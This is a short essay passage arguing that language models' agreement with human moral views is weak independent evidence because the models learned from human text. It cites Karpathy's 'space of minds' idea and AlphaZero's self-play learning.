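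Language models can state moral views, and their origins are in some ways stranger than an octopus's. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy, an AI researcher, describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. He argues that evolution gave animals drives for survival, status and reproduction, whereas developers train language models to imitate human text, then to earn rewards on set tasks and please their users. He also notes that the models don't die when they fail at a task. He calls them humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, though he considers the contact muddled because they learned from human writing.

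That qualification matters more for morals than for most subjects. A model that condemns slavery was trained on millions of sentences that condemn it, and models trained only on old texts tend to repeat old prejudices. A model's agreement with us about morality is therefore little independent evidence. If its moral views correlated at 0.9 with ours because of their common source (an invented figure), the effective sample size of the two kinds of mind would be 2/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.05.

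A model whose values appeared nowhere in its training text would be more informative, because copying couldn't explain them. So would a system that learned without human examples. AlphaZero, a program Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and soon played both better than any person. But it has no moral views to compare with ours.
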